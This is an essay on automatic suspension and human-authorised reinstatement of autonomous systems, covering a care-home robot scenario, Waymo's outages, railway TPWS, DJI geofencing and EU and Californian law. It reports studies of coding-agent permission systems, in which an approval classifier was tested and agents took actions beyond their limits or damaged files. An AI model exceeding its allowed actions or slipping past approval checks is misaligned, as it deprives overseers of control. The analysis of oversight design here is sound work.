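| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Human review alone caught 143 dangerous commands. The classifier alone would have caught 937, and using both would have caught 943, only six more. The testers' catch rate also fell with repetition, from about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

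Anthropic published these results to support making the classifier the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers had none of their own files at risk, and people guarding real work might check more carefully. Still, the artificial setting alone does not easily explain the drop from 17% to 5%, since the setting was artificial from the start.

The 97% approval rate is weaker evidence. If an agent makes 10,000 requests, ten of them dangerous, a careful developer might refuse all ten, plus 290 that are harmless but unwanted. A careless developer might refuse 300 at random and catch, on average, 0.3 of the dangerous ones. Both approve 97%. The rate therefore does not show how well people judge requests unless the share they should refuse is known.

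For reinstatement, that share can sometimes be estimated. In the fleet of 1,000 robots, about 9% of the suspensions involved a real fault. A reviewer who handled 440 cases in 20 days should therefore find about 40 robots that are not ready to return on the first request. If she approved 97% of these requests, she refused only about 13 and missed at least two-thirds of the faulty robots, even if every refusal was right.

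The same Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before it starts work. They might reject a plan for its style rather than because it is dangerous, but they clearly do not approve everything by reflex. A plan probably gives them more to judge than a request to run one command, and it comes up less often.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes another experiment, in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Some participants approved each action, some had an AI model review the actions, and some wrote policies in advance about which consequences to allow. People explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond the agent's proper limits. The policies blocked fewer such actions than either of the other methods, so replacing repeated approvals with a user's own rules does not necessarily help.

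Salerno and colleagues found, from 18 interviews and 115 survey responses, that developers' scrutiny varied with trust, time pressure, the importance of the task and the consequences of an action. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because people may approve out of fatigue. Robot suppliers should be equally cautious about software that offers to authorise the next reinstatement automatically after a person has authorised twenty in a row.

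### Reading the wrong thing carefully

People who carefully review an autonomous system's output can still approve its actions without close inspection. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking at it closely. Deleting a file or reading a password may leave no trace in the finished code, so code review would not reveal it.

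In a survey, developers who knew of security or privacy incidents reported approving actions without close review more often than those who did not. Heavy users may hear about more incidents and face more requests, so the survey does not show that awareness makes people careless. It does give some reason to doubt that telling reviewers about past accidents will be enough to make them review carefully. The sample was not meant to represent developers in general.

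A request for approval may also contain too little information for the reviewer to judge it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files, and counts problems with user review as a factor in 105. Of those 105, 80 involved a user who had let the agent act without asking, and 31 involved an uninformative request (some reports fall into both groups). For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code that file contains.

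A reinstatement form can be just as opaque. A manager who reads "Clear fault 4417?" cannot judge whether to reinstate the robot. She would have a reason to refuse if the form said, "The robot drove into the dementia wing because it treated an open fire door as a route. The supplier has not changed the planner. Return it to lunch rounds?" Salerno and colleagues similarly recommend that permission systems show the consequences of an action and whether the user can undo it.

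When approval requests become tiresome, people turn them off. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent approve everything in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rises with experience. It may be reasonable for a developer to turn off the requests for harmless work in a sealed test environment. But a manager who turned off reinstatement checks in the same way would remove the human authorisation that the rule requires.

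If reviewers of the 22 daily flags did no better than Anthropic's testers, they would send about 1.7 of the two faulty robots back to work each day, and automatic suspension would do little more than delay their return. Reviewers ought to do better, because they have half an hour per case rather than a few seconds and already know that the robot breached a limit. If cases pile up, though, they will have less time for each one.

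### San Francisco, December 2025

On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, where Waymo had about 1,000 driverless taxis. Waymo had designed the cars to treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but in some cases they also requested confirmation from a remote worker that it was safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that a sudden rise in these requests created a backlog. Some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion.

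Each of these cars had sent human reviewers a query about one junction, like the car in SAE International's example that stopped for an empty bag. None had breached a limit or lost its permission to operate, so the blackout is evidence about how many queries reviewers can handle, not about how well people make reinstatement decisions.

Tow-truck operators said they had spent hours removing Waymo's cars, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The city's mayor said he had heard of cars blocking emergency vehicles and had asked Waymo's chief executive to get them off the road. Waymo suspended its service that evening, had its cars pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves. It resumed service on Sunday afternoon.

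Outside experts suspected that the blackout had also cut the mobile network between the cars and the remote staff. Waymo's account mentions only the backlog. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law scholar Bryant Walker Smith speculates that the staff may have answered, but the cars may have rejected every suggested action. In that case, more reviewers would not have cleared the junctions. He also speculates that Waymo may have had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests.

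Waymo's main fix reduces the need for human confirmation. The company introduced confirmation requests as a precaution when it had fewer cars. It is now giving the whole fleet information about power cuts so that the cars can cross dark junctions more decisively. It also promised better emergency procedures, closer work with the city and updated training for emergency crews. Removing the human decision makes sense here because the cars already had a rule for dark junctions and had used it thousands of times.

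### How long the queue gets

Scattered suspensions are manageable. If each flag takes 30 minutes to review, the fleet's 22 daily flags require 11 person-hours, which two people could cover.

The wait depends on how busy the reviewers are. Let s be the time one review takes, and u the share of a reviewer's time that reviews take up. If flags arrive at random and one reviewer is always on duty, queueing theory gives the average wait before a review begins:

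s × u / (2 × (1 − u))

The table applies this to the fleet's 20-hour working day.

| Flags a day | Hours of review | Share of reviewer's time (u) | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 11 | 55% | 18 minutes |
| 30 | 15 | 75% | 45 minutes |
| 36 | 18 | 90% | 2 hours 15 minutes |
| 40 | 20 | 100% | Grows without limit |

A 64% increase in flags, from 22 to 36 a day, makes the average wait more than seven times as long. A company that staffs its review desk for an average day will therefore have long delays on a moderately bad one. It will also be tempted to shorten the reviews. At ten minutes each, even 40 flags take less than seven hours to review, but a reviewer may not find the cause of a fault in ten minutes.

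Waits are longer when one event stops many machines. If 300 vehicles stop at once and ten reviewers spend two minutes on each, every reviewer has 30 vehicles to release. The last vehicles wait about an hour, and the average wait is about half an hour. Two minutes is also very little time to judge whether a vehicle should be released. If the same reviewers took the 30 minutes allowed for a robot's flag, they would need 15 hours.

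Requests can also keep arriving while the reviewers work. If each of the 300 vehicles reaches a dark junction every five minutes, they make 3,600 crossings an hour. Ten reviewers can answer 300 requests an hour, so they keep up only if fewer than one crossing in 12 leads to a request. On a normal day, with one broken traffic light in the city, a car that sent a request at every dark junction would add little to the reviewers' work.

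Cars waiting in the road then block others, which may also request help. Jarmak describes a similar effect in computer systems, where repeated requests add to the load just when the system is least able to handle them. Remedies there include limiting how much new work the system accepts and reserving some capacity for recovery. Waymo limited new work in this sense when it suspended its service, but only after the streets had filled up.

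### One decision for many machines

If one cause has stopped hundreds of vehicles, a reviewer can investigate it once and release them all. In the blackout, someone who had confirmed the power cut could in principle have answered hundreds of requests with one instruction about dark junctions. Some coding agents already group decisions similarly. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes ACE, a research design that replaces step-by-step requests with one decision about a whole plan. Devin, a commercial agent, asks for approval of its plan and then of the finished code changes.

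A group decision also spreads any mistake to the whole group. Suppose three of the 300 vehicles have faults of their own. If the reviewer inspects ten chosen at random, she has about a 90% chance of seeing none of the three. Sampling is a poor way to find rare faults, so each vehicle should pass its own automatic checks before the group release applies to it. A person should review any that fail.

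The order of release also matters. Smith noticed that some of Waymo's cars were blocking others, so a first-come, first-served queue could release a car that was still blocked. It would be better to start with vehicles that block emergency routes, then those at the front of each jam.

Tiered authority saves time by matching the reviewer to the case. If 18 of the 22 daily flags need only a five-minute check by a shift supervisor and the other four need an hour from an engineer, total review time falls from 11 hours to five and a half, although each difficult case gets twice as much time as before. Salem's revised procedure similarly divided restart decisions between the operations manager and the general manager.

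A tiered system works only if people can tell the tiers apart. In 2005 the British railway relaxed the reporting rules for TPWS stops to reduce disruption from stops at buffers and speed restrictions. But the cab light looked the same for those stops as for one at a red signal. Some drivers reported a TPWS stop as a late response to the warning horn, sometimes because they believed it was one. A robot's monitor should therefore assign the tier from what it recorded, and staff should be able to move a case up but not down.

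### Time limits and second opinions

A time limit can protect people or put them in danger, depending on what expires. Before shunting, the freight driver at Purley had pressed an override that prevents TPWS from stopping a train at a red signal. The override expired about a minute before he passed the signal, so TPWS stopped his train. But the brake application was also designed to expire after about a minute, so it could not hold the train until he had called the signaller.

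Permissions and overrides should therefore expire automatically, but a suspension should last until a person lifts it. If suspensions expired too, robots would return to service without review whenever the queue was long enough. If the manager has not looked at a suspended robot within, say, two hours, the case should go to her deputy while the robot stays out of service.

Limiting reviewers' workload may also help. The decline among Anthropic's testers suggests that people should take turns at repetitive approvals or handle fewer per session. A person reviewing robot cases is unlikely to reach 50 in a shift if each takes half an hour, but a remote assistant who spends two minutes on each could do so in under two hours.

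An independent reviewer is under less pressure to reinstate a machine than someone who loses money while it is idle. An engineer from another site, for instance, would not have to find a carer to push the trolleys at noon. But she would know less about the building, so she would need the local manager's findings, and the home would wait longer for an answer. That delay is easier to justify for the four difficult cases a day than for the 18 simple ones.

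A second reviewer is most useful when they can notice what the first missed. The two people at the train company agreed about Bethnal Green because they shared the same concern and lacked the same information. The signaller, who could see the other train, would have refused. Similarly, Anthropic's testers refused about 15% of the dangerous commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. The second figure is based on only six refusals, but it suggests that human review helped least with the dangerous commands the classifier missed.

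Claude Code still returns to human approval when the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session. People then have fewer decisions to make, and they make them when the repeated blocks are a warning that something is wrong. They may well pay more attention to these decisions than to the fiftieth routine request, but the experiment did not test this.

A company can test its own reviewers by placing files with known faults among the real cases. The reviewer's decisions on these files should not affect any actual robot, just as Anthropic's planted commands never ran. If a reviewer catches all of 29 planted faults, the company can be 95% confident that she catches at least 90% of similar faults. At one planted file a week, the test takes nearly seven months, so a small home would have to share test files and results with other homes that use the same robot.

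## Which laws require either half, and who answers for the decision?

Most current laws on autonomous systems leave suspension to a person or a public authority rather than an automated monitor, and several don't specify who may reinstate a suspended system. A company that wants automatic suspension and human-authorised reinstatement must therefore write much of that rule itself, including who answers for a reinstatement that goes wrong.

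### A duty to suspend in the EU AI Act

Most duties in the European Union's AI Act apply only to high-risk systems. The Act divides these duties between the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. Suppose a water company uses AI to control the pumps that maintain the pressure in a town's supply, and the Act classes the system as high-risk. One night the system starts running a pump against a closed valve.

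The European Commission's *Article 26* web page lists the company's duties as deployer. If the company has reason to consider that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the national authority without undue delay, and it "shall suspend the use of that system". The threshold is low, but the company has to notice the problem and judge it. The article does not require a monitor to withdraw permission automatically.

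The article sets no rule for how the suspension ends. The water company could resume the next morning with only a shift manager's spoken approval. Other articles of the Act cover parts of the process.

| Article | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system logs events automatically throughout its life | Whether the log must show who ended a suspension |
| 14 | A person can interrupt the system and bring it to a halt in a safe state | Whether the system should also stop by itself |
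| 20 | A provider with reason to think its system breaches the Act corrects, withdraws, disables or recalls it | Who confirms that the correction works |
| 26 | The deployer suspends a risky system and keeps its logs for at least six months | Who may resume, and on what evidence |
| 72 | The provider collects data after sale and evaluates continuing compliance | Which results should reduce the system's authority |
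| 73 | The provider reports serious incidents, normally within 15 days at most | Whether the system may run in the meantime |
| 79 | National authorities can demand corrections, then restrict, prohibit or withdraw the system | What evidence would justify lifting a restriction |

Under Article 73, the provider must also inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This protects the evidence needed to decide on reinstatement, because a quick software fix can erase the fault before anyone understands it.

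The Act has a strict rule on recorded authorisation, but it covers police use of AI to identify suspects from recorded footage. Police need permission from a judge or an administrative authority, in advance or within 48 hours, except for a first identification based on objective facts. If refused permission, they must stop at once and delete the data. They must also record each use in the police file. The Act does not apply this combination of an independent decision-maker, a deadline and a record to systems returning after a suspension.

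The high-risk duties do not bind the water company yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments, came into force on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). It postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). It also narrowed the definition of a "safety component" (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026), so some systems may no longer count as high-risk.

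The tray robot will probably not fall under Article 26. The omnibus moved machinery to a different section of the Act's annex, and EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that the Act's technical obligations for high-risk AI no longer apply to machines directly. The Act as first adopted did not apply Article 26 to products in that section either. The Commission must add AI requirements for machines to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028.

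### When a machine may restart itself

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, so it may govern the robot without those additions for up to 18 months. Under the consolidated text, EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), a machine may start only when someone deliberately operates a control, and the same applies to restarting it after a stoppage, "whatever the cause".

The regulation then makes an exception for machines in automatic mode, which may restart without intervention provided that this does not lead to a hazardous situation. A tray robot is in automatic mode for nearly all its working life, so the exception matters more to the care home than the rule does. It sensibly lets the robot move off after braking for a resident. After the robot's drive through the fire door, the manufacturer would have to argue that an unsupervised return creates no hazard, which is hard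 to do when nobody knows the cause. But the regulation does not specifically address that case, and it requires neither a named person nor a record of the restart.

The rule for emergency stops has no such exception. Releasing the button may only permit a restart, as under ISO 13850.

A remote supervisor of an autonomous mobile machine may stop it, start it or move it to a safe position only if she can see its working area, directly or indirectly, and its protective devices are working. The care-home manager would not be allowed to restart the robot from her kitchen table without a camera view of the corridor. A similar rule would have forbidden the instruction at Bethnal Green, where a controller who could not see the other train told the driver to proceed. Read literally, the rule also forbids a remote stop when the camera fails. That can hardly be the intention, and the robot's own sensors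 or stop button would then have to stop it.

The machine must not be able to operate if the supervisory function is inactive. This requires automatic suspension, but the rule doesn't require the suspension to continue once the connection returns, so under the exception for automatic mode the robot might set off again as soon as the Wi-Fi recovers.

Another provision, which resembles an ODD, covers machines with self-evolving behaviour that are designed for varying levels of autonomy. The control system must not make such a machine act outside its defined task and movement space. If the tray robot's planner continues to learn during use, the robot's trip into the dementia wing could put the manufacturer in breach of this design requirement, as well as breaking the home's own limits.

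Such machines must also record data on their software's safety decisions and keep it for one year. A log of interventions and safety software versions must be kept for five years after each upload. Both records are kept only to prove to a national authority, on request, that the machine complies. The regulation therefore gives the manager no right to the data she needs for her own investigation, so the home should secure that right in the purchase contract.

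### California's notices

Since 1 July 2026, police in California have been able to issue a notice to the manufacturer when they see an apparent traffic violation by a driverless car. Under the procedure in California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), the officer can, for example, leave the notice where the car's registration papers are kept. The manufacturer must send it to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it, or within 24 hours if the officer marks it for priority review because the driving seemed dangerous.

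The notice resembles a non-conformance flag, except that a police officer raises it instead of a monitor, and it doesn't suspend anything. A car that ran a red light can therefore keep driving after the notice, though the company might have its permit suspended under the memo if it files late. The memo also doesn't define "receipt". A notice left in a glovebox could go unread until the car returns to its depot, and it is unclear whether the filing period would already have started.

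Speedway Media's *Who Gets a Ticket When a Driverless Car Is Pulled Over?* (2026) describes a faster power in the same package of rules. Local emergency officials can order driverless cars to clear an area within two minutes, and a company that ignores the order risks its permit. The article also reports Koopman's view that a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a large technology company, but that a documented series of violations lets the DMV act on patterns. The reset rules on a factory floor do not provide for using flags this way.

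### Waymo's two freeway pauses

Waymo's cars lost access to freeways twice in 2026, and a different party controlled their return each time. In May, the company withdrew them itself after they tried to drive through construction sites. It recalled 3,800 vehicles in June and resumed freeway service in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026).

The same hazard recurred on 5 November, when three Waymo cars entered a closed work zone on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another Waymo car tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, the DMV changed Waymo's permit to bar its driverless cars from California's freeways. Potter (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV saw a pattern that earlier corrective measures had not fixed.

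This time the company needs the DMV's approval to end the suspension in California, and it has to show that it has taken "effective corrective actions" against the deficiencies that led to the order. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), this means safe driving around construction zones and emergency vehicles. The DMV also kept the decision on reinstatement when it suspended Cruise's permits in 2023.

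The case gives some support to the view that an outside authority should have decided in July too, since Waymo judged its own repair and the repair did not hold. But the DMV might have accepted the same evidence. Waymo also expanded its California service area in August, so its cars may simply have met more roadworks. The case more clearly supports requiring better evidence: the person who signs off on a fix for construction zones should ask for tests in work zones that the engineers did not use to develop it.

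The DMV issued its order six days after the Burlingame incident, because people had to learn of it and decide what to do. If Waymo had programmed its fleet to treat entry into a closed work zone as a breach, the cars could have lost freeway permission that same night. However, the DMV chose a fairly narrow suspension that let the cars keep working on surface streets. Waymo voluntarily left the freeways in other states, where the DMV has no authority.

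### Britain and the United Nations

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a minister, the Secretary of State, authorises self-driving vehicles and may vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation, for example when a vehicle no longer meets the conditions for it. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027, with pilot services allowed earlier under a separate permit scheme.

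The United Nations regulation on driverless systems, adopted in June 2026, requires manufacturers to run a safety management system, present a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough) and report on how their vehicles perform in service. Like other UN vehicle regulations, it works through type approval. A national authority approves a type of vehicle and must act if later vehicles do not conform, so an official again decides whether to withdraw permission.

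| Law | Who or what suspends | Who may end the suspension |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | The deployer | Not stated |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Protective devices, the control system or a person | A person at the controls, or the machine itself where that creates no hazard |
| California's vehicle rules | The DMV | The DMV, after corrective action |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | The Secretary of State | The Secretary of State |
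| UN regulation of June 2026 | The national approval authority | The national approval authority |

Of the five laws, only the Machinery Regulation centres on automatic suspension, and it is also the one that most readily allows automatic reinstatement. Under the vehicle laws, people decide both when to suspend a system and when to reinstate it. None of the five requires automatic suspension together with human-authorised reinstatement, as American law does for a reactor that exceeds a safety limit.

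### Who answers for the threshold

When a robot is suspended automatically, nobody makes that decision at the time, so whoever set the limit is responsible for it. That person is also responsible if the robot should have been suspended but wasn't. If the robot hits someone in the dementia wing before its monitor reacts, an investigator should ask who drew the boundary, who chose the waiting time and who approved the monitor's sensitivity.

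These are often different people. The supplier ships the robot with a two-second delay, an installer draws the map, and after the fifth false alarm the home asks for a longer delay. With a twenty-second delay, the robot could travel 16 metres past the fire door before the monitor acted. Sharma and Pursiainen warn that delegating decisions to autonomous systems blurs responsibility among designers, operators and owners, and a threshold adjusted by three parties is an example.

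The Machinery Regulation requires the manufacturer to design the machine so that neither operators nor the machine itself can change its settings in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation. A supplier that lets the home type in "20" therefore cannot put all the blame on the home. But anyone who makes a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's duties. A modification, physical or digital, is substantial if it is unplanned and creates a new hazard or increases a risk, so that certain new protective measures are required. A home that hires a programmer to rewrite the robot's planner after a suspension might be making a substantial modification.

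Eide and Holt's *ARC-2* leaves a similar question open, as it does not fully specify whether authorising a robot is the duty of the provider, the deployer or both. Until a law or a contract decides, the home should at least keep a dated record of every threshold, who set it and the reason for any change.

### What a signature adds

A reinstatement is easier to trace because somebody signed it. Supporters of signatures argue that having to sign changes what people do beforehand. A manager who knows she will be liable for what she signs has a reason to ask what caused the breach, and the supplier has a reason to answer because she can refuse to sign.

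A signed authorisation also records what the signer knew. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a digital licence for AI systems that makes this record precise. An audit package holds the evidence, the test results, the rules applied and the decision. Software computes a hash of the package, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents, and the signed certificate includes that hash. Neither the certifier nor the operator can later deny the conditions on which the system was allowed to run. If a required type of evidence is missing, the assessment cannot go ahead. The certificate also has an expiry date, and the certifier can suspend or revoke it.

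A hash proves that nobody changed the file, but not that the contents were true or that the signatory understood them. Saparning's scoring rule, for example, is easy to misread. It approves a system only if each of five scores reaches a minimum, and one of them, "Risk", is defined as the expected probability and severity of harm. Taken literally, the rule would pass a more dangerous system more easily. The scale is presumably meant to run the other way, but a manager who signed because the risk score was 90 would need to know whether a high score meant more danger or less.

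### Blame for the nearest person

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish objects that someone can be held responsible for a failure they had little control over. She calls that person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person takes the blame for the failure, which protects the reputation of the technology.

One of her examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. When a light on their panel went out, operators believed that a relief valve had closed, but the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Much of the early blame fell on the operators, although they had acted on the information the designers had given them.

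The aftermath of the Tempe crash partly fits the pattern. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal liability for Uber. The operator was charged with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She was far from blameless, but she had not chosen to delay the braking or to work alone. Elish's objection is that the blame does not match the person's control, and it can hold even when that person is at fault.

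The care-home manager is exposed in the same way. She did not write the planner and can't read its code. With lunch forty minutes away, she relies on a report from the supplier, which wants its robot back at work. If the robot then hurts someone, her signature will be the easiest evidence to find.

She has an advantage over the Tempe operator because nothing moves while she thinks, so she has time to decide. But this helps only if she can refuse. If the home has sold its trolleys and dismissed the staff who pushed them, refusing means no lunch, so her choice is largely a formality.

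The law can limit the shifting of blame. Britain's Act gives the person in the driving seat of an authorised car immunity from many driving offences while the car drives itself, and makes an authorised company answerable for how the car drives. The person must still take over when the car issues a proper request. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, including software, without proof of negligence. A third party's mistake does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. A resident could therefore claim in full from the robot's maker even if the manager had signed carelessly.

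These rules protect the injured person's claim and, in Britain, the driver, but the manager can still be dismissed, professionally disciplined or prosecuted.

### A record that protects the person who signs

A good reinstatement record can show how much control the person who signed it had. The table is an example of such a record for the robot that drove through the fire door.

| Item | Example entry |
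|---|---|
| Trigger | Left the approved area at 11:52 through an open fire door. Boundary set by the installer, waiting time by the supplier. |
| Cause found | The planner treated the open door as a route. Confirmed by replaying the log. |
| Correction | A software update marks every fire door as a wall. Signed by the supplier's engineer. |
| Evidence | Twenty test runs past the open door, none through it. Log and video attached. |
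| Remaining doubt | Twenty runs cannot exclude an occasional failure. Nobody has tested other doors. |
| Scope restored | Lunch round only, with a carer alongside for two weeks. Lapses after that unless renewed. |
| Signatory | Facilities manager. May refuse, has no part in the kitchen budget, and had two hours and full access to the log. |

The entry on remaining doubt is probably the best answer to Elish. Twenty clean runs show, at 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 14%. A manager who records this and sends a carer along has made a reasonable decision under uncertainty. If the form only let her write "fault cleared", she would be vouching for something she could not know.

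The record also divides the decision by what each person controls. The engineer signs for the software, because only the supplier can change it. The manager signs for the building, the staff and the scope of the work. If the planner fails again, the engineer's signature shows who claimed to have fixed it. Each person may be tempted to rely on the other, so each signature should cover a stated part of the form.

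The last entry helps a later reader judge whether the manager's signature reflected a real decision. If she had ten minutes to decide, no access to the log and a bonus tied to the robot's hours, whoever gave her the job is largely at fault. The home should also file her refusals, because a record of refusals that management respected is good evidence that she was free to say no.

The evidence behind a decision has to be kept for as long as the signed form. Article 26 allows a deployer to delete logs after six months in some cases, and the Machinery Regulation requires data on safety decisions to be kept for a year. Under the Product Liability Directive, an injured person generally has three years to bring a claim from when they knew of the damage, the defect and who was liable. If the home deletes the log after a year but keeps the form, an investigator in the second year will have the manager's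 name but little to explain her decision.

### DJI removes the lock

By contrast, the drone maker DJI removed an enforced limit. In 2013 it had introduced geofencing, which compares a drone's position with a map of restricted areas and by default keeps it out of them. Fortune (2015) reported that an update would let users with verified accounts temporarily unlock some of these areas or authorise their own flights there. Other flights required an application to DJI.

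From 13 January 2025, DJI (2025) replaced the no-fly zones in its main American products with "Enhanced Warning Zones". The app alerts the pilot, who can continue flying. Pilots still need permission from the FAA, and DJI stresses that the operator is ultimately responsible. DJI had begun making the same change in parts of Europe a year earlier.

DJI gives practical reasons. A pilot could get instant approval through the FAA's automated system and still have to wait for a DJI employee to review an application. The delay was worst for rescue services. DJI's map also used a different standard from the FAA's for the airspace around airports, so the two did not always match. No regulator had required geofencing in more than ten years.

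The point about double approval is strong, because DJI's reviewer had no legal authority over the airspace and could add little to a decision the FAA had already made. But the lock also stopped people who had never asked the FAA, while a warning stops only those who heed it. DJI could have kept that protection and removed most of the delay by opening the lock automatically for anyone with proof of FAA approval.

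The outcome is uncertain. DJI reports "no evidence of increased risk" in Europe, but this is the company's own assessment, published without figures. A fair test would compare incursions per thousand flights before and after the change.

Holding someone responsible afterwards also depends on finding the pilot. A few days before the American change, a drone hit a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* reported that the drone may not have been broadcasting its identity, so the FBI had to find the pilot by other means. The FBI found him and he later pleaded guilty, but the aircraft had already been out of service for days during a major fire.

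DJI's policy assumes a pilot who sees the warning and chooses whether to fly. The tray robot has no pilot when it reaches the fire door, and a warning on its screen might reach only a resident with dementia, so warnings can't replace automatic suspension there. DJI's complaint about double approval does apply to the home's reinstatement procedure. Once the manager has signed, a second unlocking step at the supplier's office is worth the wait only if the supplier checks something she cannot.
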